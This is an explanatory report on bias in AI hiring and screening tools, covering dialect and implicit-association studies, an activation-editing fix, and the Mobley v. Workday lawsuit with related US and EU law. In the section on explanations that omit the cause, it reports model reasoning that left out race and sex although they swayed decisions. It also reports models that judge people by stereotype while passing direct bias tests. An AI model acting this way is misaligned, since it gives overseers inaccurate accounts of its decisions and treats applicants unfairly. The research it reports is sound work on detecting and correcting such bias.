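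Together, these results make a large, consistent penalty for Black or female names unlikely in recent models that answer a simple interview question. A small preference for these names is common in models from 2024 onwards, and it is no more lawful than a penalty. The evidence of harm is clearer for age, but it comes from one study, which tested mid-sized open models on short, artificial profiles.

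### From a bare model to a hiring product

An employer rarely uses a model in the form that these researchers tested. A hiring product adds its own instructions, extracts text from the résumé, sets a cut-off and usually passes the result to a recruiter. Keita and colleagues describe earlier work in which realistic details about the employer brought out biases that simpler prompts missed. A recruiter who makes the final decision may not remove these biases. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025), biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions.

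Correspondence audits also cannot detect most disparate impact, because they hold qualifications equal. Suppose a model ignores names but marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment. It would pass every test in the table, yet it would reject more mothers than fathers if mothers more often take time off to look after children. An auditor needs real applicants' results to detect this. Vendors seldom share those results, and some applicants have sued over products they suspect of discrimination, as in the case against the software company Workday.

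A vendor's average can hide disparities in individual jobs. Among applicants who stated their race, the software in the pymetrics data recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants across all jobs. The ratio of 0.90 satisfies the four-fifths rule, under which US regulators look more closely if one group's selection rate is below 0.8 of the highest group's. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below 0.8 in 10.6 per cent of positions, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023, but its guidance allows a vendor to combine data from several employers, so a product could pass even though some of the jobs it screens for would fail.

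## Dialect and unstated reasons: bias that language models do not report

Audits that change only an applicant's name test a cue that developers have known about for years. A language model can also infer someone's background from the way they write or the college they attended. Several research teams have found that models still produce stereotyped judgements from indirect cues, even if they reject racial stereotypes when asked about them. A model's written explanation of its decision can omit the cue.

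### The same message in two dialects

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models judge people by their use of it. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation uses "I am" instead of "I be". The prompts given to the models never mentioned race.

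The researchers put each text into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says [text] tends to be", and recorded how probable the model considered various next words. A word's link to the dialect is the average of

log (probability after the dialect text ÷ probability after the standard text).

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2 per cent after the dialect text and 1 per cent after the standard text, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive. If the dialect makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

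The team tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The three older models' strongest associations with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", words that Americans had also chosen to describe Black people in a 1933 study. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the sharpest contrast. When the prompt named African Americans, these models' strongest associations with the group were all positive (for example "brilliant"), but their strongest associations with speakers of the dialect were all negative.

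The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They tended to match its speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7 per cent of the time for defendants who used African American English and 22.8 per cent for those who used standard English. Courts don't decide cases this way, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size in practice.

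### Why human feedback missed it

In training with human feedback, a common part of post-training, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. They scored the models' strongest associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
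|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The change in the second row is small enough that it could be due to chance. Larger models likewise showed less prejudice when the prompt named the group, but more when it used the dialect without naming the group.

According to the researchers, developers remove the racism they recognise by filtering openly racist text from the training data and using human feedback to discourage openly racist answers. But common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally, so the model keeps the bias it learned from the web. Feedback may even make this bias worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during this training, often give lower scores to texts in African American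 English. The dialect makes up at most 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training datasets.

### Newer models and German dialects

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Even when the models rated each tweet separately, they rated the standard versions more favorably. The average gap for being articulate was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations. When the models saw both versions together, most gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's grew by about half on average. The increase was not consistent across other versions of Llama, but it is a concern for hiring, where software often ranks applicants against each other.

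Language models also show dialect bias in German. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, including Bavarian, with standard German versions. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, and found bias against dialect writers in all of them. In one task, models had to suggest which of two writers should apply to be a psychiatrist and which should apply to be a farmworker. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave dialect writers the jobs that need less education. Germans tend to think of dialect speakers as friendly, but the models associated them with unfriendliness. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

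In both studies, naming the dialect could increase the bias, whereas in the earlier work, naming African Americans had reduced it. These results are compatible if developers train models not to insult racial groups but pay little attention to dialects, so that training protects only the groups they have thought of.

Dialect carries information besides race. A tweet in African American English may look informal, and translators may have made the standard English versions more formal. Hofmann and colleagues therefore compared unpaired tweets that Black and white users were likely to have written, and got similar results. They also tested Appalachian English and noisy text, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing could not adequately explain the stereotypes. Nor does informality explain the German results well, since encyclopedia articles are fairly formal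 in any dialect. Although an employer may reasonably want standard English for some jobs, a defendant's dialect is not a reason to convict.

### Word associations in models that pass bias tests

Dialect is one of several indirect ways to look for bias. Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. Many people are faster when the pairings fit a stereotype, even if they say they reject it. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the test for language models. The model gets a shuffled list of words about, say, weddings and offices, and has to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is

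share of wedding words given to Julia + share of office words given to Ben − 1.

If Julia gets 3 of 7 wedding words and Ben gets 6 of 7 office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. A score of 1 means every word followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall pattern.

On direct tests, GPT-4 had correctly declined to choose between two people 98 per cent of the time when the question did not contain enough information to decide. But on average the eight models in the study, including GPT-4, showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black".

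Bai and colleagues then asked the models to write short profiles of two people and assign each a role. GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the white candidate for an executive one. The study's test statistics imply that about 61 per cent of decisions across all the models followed the stereotype, compared with the 50 per cent expected from an unbiased model. The models refused about a fifth of these requests but none of the word tests. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time.

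Later studies have found similar patterns in other areas. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly linked negative words to transgender people in word tests in several languages. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a study of clinical decisions, 66.4 per cent of valid answers followed a discriminatory pattern.

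A model may identify the stereotype afterwards if someone asks. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT completed a word test and immediately pointed out the bias in its answers when asked "Could you be wrong?" The wording of the question probably matters, because GPT-4 largely failed to find the bias when Bai and colleagues asked it to moderate its own responses.

### Do word associations predict decisions?

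The words "black" and "white" are also colours, which makes some of these results hard to interpret. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. Agreement with openly racist statements fell from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent, but in word tests the share of answers linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the share was 38.5 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from an unbiased model.

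The researchers then examined a smaller Llama model's internal activity and found that, after post-training, it mostly represented "black" in these tests as a colour. When they replaced that activity with activity from a phrase that was clearly about race, stereotyped answers fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. They argue that the model's safety training has no effect unless the model represents the word as racial. A sceptic could object that linking the colour black with bad things is weak evidence of how a model would treat a Black applicant. The result with names supports this objection for this test, but it does not explain the results for Julia and Ben or for dialect.

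Some models' scores also depend on whether they reason before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated 15 of the word tests. Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18 but hardly changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1.

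Bai and colleagues found that when GPT-4 scored one point higher on the word test, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high. A 50 per cent chance at a score of 0, for example, would rise to about 73 per cent at a score of 1. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word choices could have influenced its decision. The researchers also acknowledge that the decisions closely resembled the word tests. A high score is therefore a reason to test real decisions rather than rely on the score alone.

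### How realistic details brought bias back

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models make interview decisions on real résumés from information technology. They changed the names to signal race and sex, and gave the models one of four instructions not to discriminate. In this simple test, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

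The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, an open model. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. When these three had to write out their reasoning first, the gaps disappeared. The gaps returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. For this test, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone. The largest gap across all the tests was 12 points.

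The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description made little difference, and it remains unclear why the added details matter.

This is the opposite of the bias in GPT-4's choice of secretary and executive, and name-based audits also disagree about the direction of bias. The tasks differ. Bai and colleagues made the model divide a good and a bad job between two people, while Karvonen and Marks asked about one applicant at a time and warned against discrimination. Post-training may teach a model to favour Black applicants when it is clearly making a hiring decision, without removing its association between race and status.

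Removing names was not enough to prevent bias. The researchers added one line to anonymous résumés saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. The open models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory, which have mostly white students. A college can also suggest prestige or region, so the researchers chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two areas.

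### Explanations that leave out the cause

A recruiter may not be able to catch such bias by reading the model's reasons. Karvonen and Marks tested Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. They found 63 résumés for which the decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and in all 63 cases the model's written reasoning mentioned neither. Searches of other models' explanations also found no mention of race or sex.

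Some of those decisions may have changed by chance, and in those cases the explanation omitted nothing. But a consistent gap of 10 points is unlikely to arise by chance, so race or sex probably affected at least some decisions without appearing in the stated reasons. A model could call an applicant's experience strong under one name and too limited under another. A recruiter who saw only one version would find its explanation sensible.

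Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable for tasks that a model cannot do without it. A model can easily decide on a résumé first and write a plausible justification afterwards.

### Editing the model's internal activity

Since instructions against discrimination had failed, the researchers tried to change how the model processes race and sex. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. The repair has four steps:

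1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as Black and white people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, then scale the list to length 1. This gives a direction, u, that separates the groups.
3. Find the midpoint between the two averages along that direction: b = ½ × (r₁·u + r₂·u). The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.
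4. When the model reads a new résumé, move each list of activations, v, to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the group averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and both numbers vary equally. The difference is (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8). The groups' positions along u are 7.8 and 2.8, with a midpoint of 5.3. A new résumé produces (6, 4), whose position is 6.8. Moving it back by 1.5 to the midpoint gives (5.1, 2.8). Every résumé ends up at 5.3 along u but keeps its other differences.

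The researchers derived the directions for race and sex from artificial texts, then applied them in every layer while the model read real résumés. The gaps always fell below 2.5 percentage points and usually below 1. The repair also reduced the bias from college affiliation, even though the race direction came from texts that stated or signalled race in other ways. This is the best evidence that the models were responding to race and not only to a college's prestige or location.

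To see what the repair cost in general ability, the researchers used MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions from many subjects:

| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The researchers used the midpoint because a simpler method, setting the position to zero, severely damaged the Gemma-3 models. In settings that were already unbiased, the repair changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

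Retraining a model on its answers seems less dependable, at least for dialect. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model compared the two versions side by side, the gap shrank for 4 of the 12 traits and grew for the other 8.

Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making race more prominent inside the model, the opposite of Karvonen and Marks's repair. Sun's test used an ambiguous word, and the model avoided the stereotype more often once it treated that word as racial. A résumé differs because a name or college already signals race, so removing the signal inside the model can help. The same edit could harm a model that detects racist language, because that model needs to represent race.

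The repair requires access to a model's internals, so an employer can apply it to an open model but would have to rely on the developer for a closed one such as GPT-4o. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with white applicants and men with women, mostly without detailed job descriptions, and did not test age, disability or dialect. Finding a direction for each further attribute would require its own examples, so the method cannot remove a bias that nobody has thought to look for.

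## Mobley v. Workday: using discrimination law against a hidden screening system

Researchers need access to a language model to trace bias inside it. A rejected job applicant doesn't have that access, but can sue and ask a court to order the company to hand over evidence. *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in February 2023, is the most closely watched American lawsuit of this kind over hiring software. Almost four years later, no court has decided whether the software discriminates, and the applicants still lack much of the data they need to prove that it does.

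### The applicant, the software and the defence

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out his allegations. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's hiring platform and has been rejected every time. He sent one application at 12.55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1.50 a.m. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. His résumé lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, which is enough to infer his race, sex and approximate age.

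More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the lawsuit challenges three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a job advert with those in a résumé and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, a company that Workday bought in 2024. Each employer decides whether to switch the features on.

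Workday denies discriminating and told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools are "not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". Even if that is true, it doesn't answer a claim of disparate impact, because a model can rely on proxies, as Amazon's résumé tool did. Workday's stronger argument is that it is only a software vendor and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. If recruiters ignored the scores, even a badly biased score wouldn't keep anyone from getting a job.

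### Can a software vendor be liable?

American employment law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent". The relevant laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, so a company can be liable if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

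Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire, so its maker is not an agent. Workday's software allegedly does take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agent liability, it seemed nobody would be liable for it.

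She dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to disadvantage anyone. Under the precedent she applied, knowing that a practice harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. Mobley's federal case therefore depends on disparate impact.

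Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that, under a June 2026 ruling, Workday can also be liable under Californian law for what it does at its Californian headquarters, even if the applicant and the job are in another state. Its liability does not depend on whether its customers broke the law. Lin also let one applicant argue that the software picks up signs of illness, such as medical leave, because an earlier order had allowed the applicant to add these allegations. She did not decide whether they were true. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the applicants had added it without permission.

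### The age claim

The age discrimination claim has brought in the most people. In May 2025 Lin allowed a collective action under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which older applicants could choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 2020. It includes only those whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must also have received the AI's result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically.

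At this stage the applicants needed only a plausible case that they were in a similar position, and the only effect was that the court would notify others who might want to join. Having to compete on unequal terms is enough to seek an order stopping the practice, so they did not have to show that they would have got the job. A claim for money may require more.

Workday objected that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform. That figure appears to include every rejection on the platform, whether or not AI had scored the applicant. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) describes these as applications rejected using Workday's tools, which makes the figure sound like a count of decisions by AI. More than 15,000 people have joined the case.

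Courts disagree about whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law. Two federal appeals courts have held that the law gives this protection only to existing employees, and Workday pointed out that Congress had tried and failed to extend it to applicants. In March 2026 Lin disagreed, finding the long-standing view of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, persuasive, HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately because doing so would not end the case sooner, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). A higher court could therefore still reject the age claim later, whatever the evidence shows.

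The applicants are also seeking class certification to represent others who allege discrimination based on race, sex or disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

### Identifying the practice and measuring the disparity

In a disparate impact case, applicants must first identify a specific practice. In 2024 Judge Lin accepted "algorithmic decision-making tools" as specific enough for the case to continue. Workday now argues that no single practice affected everyone, because two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and each customer configures them. Applicants who cannot examine the software will struggle to identify which part harmed them. But under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex, a court may treat a whole decision process as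 one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

The applicants then have to show a disparity. Suppose an employer's software passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio of the pass rates is

40% ÷ 60% = 0.67,

which is below the 0.8 in the four-fifths rule. This rule of thumb, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, does not apply to age, and failing it does not prove discrimination.

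Courts also look at statistical significance, because the ratio of pass rates does not show whether a gap could be due to chance. If the software passed half of each group on average, a gap as large as 60 passes to 40, with 100 applicants in each group, would arise less than 1 per cent of the time. With 10 applicants in each group, 6 passes to 4 gives the same ratio, but a gap at least that large would arise about half the time. The ratio also depends on whether passes or rejections are compared. Software that passes 98 per cent of white applicants and 95 per cent of Black applicants has a pass-rate ratio of 0.97, but it rejects Black applicants two and a half times as often.

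None of these calculations is possible without knowing whom the software scored. Suppose one applicant in five applies to an employer that has switched the tool on, and that employers without it pass half of each group:

| | Share of applicants | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool on | 20% | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Tool off | 80% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
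| All employers | 100% | 52% | 48% | 0.92 |

Anyone who saw only the last row would conclude that the tool met the four-fifths rule. The proportions are realistic, since Workday says that 112 of the employers in the applicants' statements had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not.

Workday adds that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers that used the tool and employers that didn't. If rejections are as common without the tool, something else must explain them, and the applicants also have to show that the tool caused the disparity. But statements from people who say they were rejected nearly everywhere are a poor way to detect a difference in rejection rates. Detecting one would also require records of successful applicants from both groups of employers.

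### Who holds the evidence

The court has not given the applicants those records. In 2025, when considering how to send out notices, Lin expected that Workday could retrieve people's scores, because its contracts let it open customers' data under a court order. Lin also expected that graduation years could stand in for age. But when the applicants asked for the data as evidence, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler refused in May 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She held that Workday did not control the data. CDF Labor Law (2026) quotes the contract, under which the customer owns its content. Yet some of the customers the applicants approached had told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work this out.

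Beeler also let Workday keep its bias tests secret. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, and the company said the tests were for legal advice, so attorney-client privilege covered the results. The applicants argued that Workday had given up this protection by advertising the tests in a fact sheet. Beeler ruled that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning that the tests existed.

Less than a month later, Workday told the press that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups", a claim the applicants cannot check. In an earlier order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) recorded Workday's statement that it had no data on the group membership of people in the records it used to evaluate bias. Workday may have estimated group membership, for example from names, or tested in some other way.

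The privilege is reasonable in one respect, because a company that expects to hand its results to opponents in court may decide not to test. But the privilege also gives companies a reason to test through lawyers even when they are testing partly to reassure customers. Maatman and colleagues, who work for the law firm Duane Morris, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests. A company that follows this advice can announce that it tests for bias while withholding the results.

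Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since it hires with the same tools. Those reports cover one employer out of thousands, and the standard federal form among them records race and sex but not age. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the applicants had obtained contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. If Workday's account is right, the 15,000 people in the age collective do not yet have statistical evidence for their central claim.

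### Business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives

If applicants prove that a practice caused a disparity by race or sex, the defendant can reply that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. A score for matching skills meets that standard only if it identifies people who can do the job. An employer that bought the software may not know how it calculates the score. Applicants cannot test the vendor's evidence without the scores and data on later job performance, and performance data exist only for people who were hired.

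Even then, the applicants can win if the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that does less harm. Such alternatives are often available with machine learning, because many inputs on a résumé overlap and different combinations can predict equally well. One model may rely on recent job titles and another on certificates. Even if both models make the same number of mistakes, those mistakes can affect different people.

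Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants apply, and 50 in each group could do the job well. An employer wants to interview 100 people:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants selected | 60 (45 suitable) | 50 (40 suitable) |
| Black applicants selected | 40 (35 suitable) | 50 (40 suitable) |
| Suitable people selected | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong decisions, out of 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.67 | 1.00 |

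Both models are 80 per cent accurate. An employer that uses model A gains nothing from the disparity, because model B would find just as many suitable people. A developer who trains one model and stops once it is accurate enough will not know that model B exists. Changing the target of the hospital risk score showed that such alternatives can exist in real data too.

Searching for a fairer model requires training data, computing power and a record of each person's group, and the applicants don't have access to the vendor's. The vendor could easily search while building the model, but if its lawyers direct the search, the results may be privileged. If the vendor never searches, it has no record of an alternative that it could be accused of refusing. A model that looks fairer on old data may also fail on new applicants, as Amsterdam's did, so one good test result would not prove that it is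 fairer.

Older applicants face a harder legal test. The Supreme Court has held that a defendant in an age case needs to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The defendant doesn't have to use the least harmful method, so the existence of model B would not by itself help older applicants.

### The federal retreat and the argument about quotas

The applicants have also lost the EEOC's support. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the agency backed Mobley in 2024, citing its own guidance on AI and disparate impact, but later deleted that guidance. On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. In 2026 the health department also decided to drop disparate impact from its own civil rights rules.

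The order cannot repeal Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact, and private lawsuits such as Mobley's continue. But the EEOC can demand an employer's records during an investigation, before anyone has sued. When the agency withdraws, these cases are left to private plaintiffs, who have the least access to the software.

The executive order argues that fear of liability all but forces businesses to balance their workforces by race. The four-fifths example shows how this could happen. An employer that passes 60 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants can reach a ratio of 0.8 by passing only 50 per cent of white applicants. Some white applicants would then lose an interview because of their race, without any more Black applicants getting one. An employer that doesn't understand its software may find this cheaper than defending the score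 in court.

Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race. In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had broken the law by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. The Court added that an employer may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. Choosing model B before anyone applies seems closer to designing a test than to discarding its results, though someone could object that the developer considered race in choosing it.

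Employers who look only at the ratio may resort to quotas. But without liability for disparate impact, unintended discrimination would often have no remedy. Mobley has already lost his claims of intentional discrimination, so if only intent counted, he would have no federal case even if Workday's records showed that its software rejected Black applicants twice as often as equally qualified white ones. Requiring a company to use an equally accurate but less harmful model, when one exists, addresses unintended discrimination without imposing quotas.

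Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring. California requires employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, which at least preserves evidence for a later lawsuit.

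### Laws that do not wait for a lawsuit

New York City requires annual, independent bias audits of hiring software. Employers must publish selection rates and ratios by sex and race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio. It doesn't cover age or disability, so an audit wouldn't measure bias against the largest group in the Workday case. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers initially decide whether theirs do.

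Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but the city has enforced the law weakly. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Colorado's law imposes a broader duty, requiring employers that use high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. The state postponed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026, which was still the planned date when HR Dive reported on the law in March.

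A lawsuit against another vendor, Eightfold AI, does not depend on proving discrimination. Job applicants allege the company gathered information about them from unverified outside sources and ranked them by "likelihood of success" without their knowledge or consent. They argue that these rankings are consumer reports, like the credit reports that lenders buy. If a court agrees, applicants would have the right to see their reports and dispute errors, and employers would have to give them a copy before rejecting them based on it. This would reduce secrecy more directly than Mobley's case has. But even an accurate report can put one group at a disadvantage, and applicants could not tell from their own reports how the software treats others.

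The EU's AI Act classes software for sifting job applications as high-risk and places duties on developers before they sell it. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and developers must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Where strictly necessary, they may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. A developer under these rules would find it hard to justify having no information about groups in its test data. Rejected applicants can also ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision.

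Developers of hiring software generally assess their own compliance, so much depends on how closely regulators check. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.
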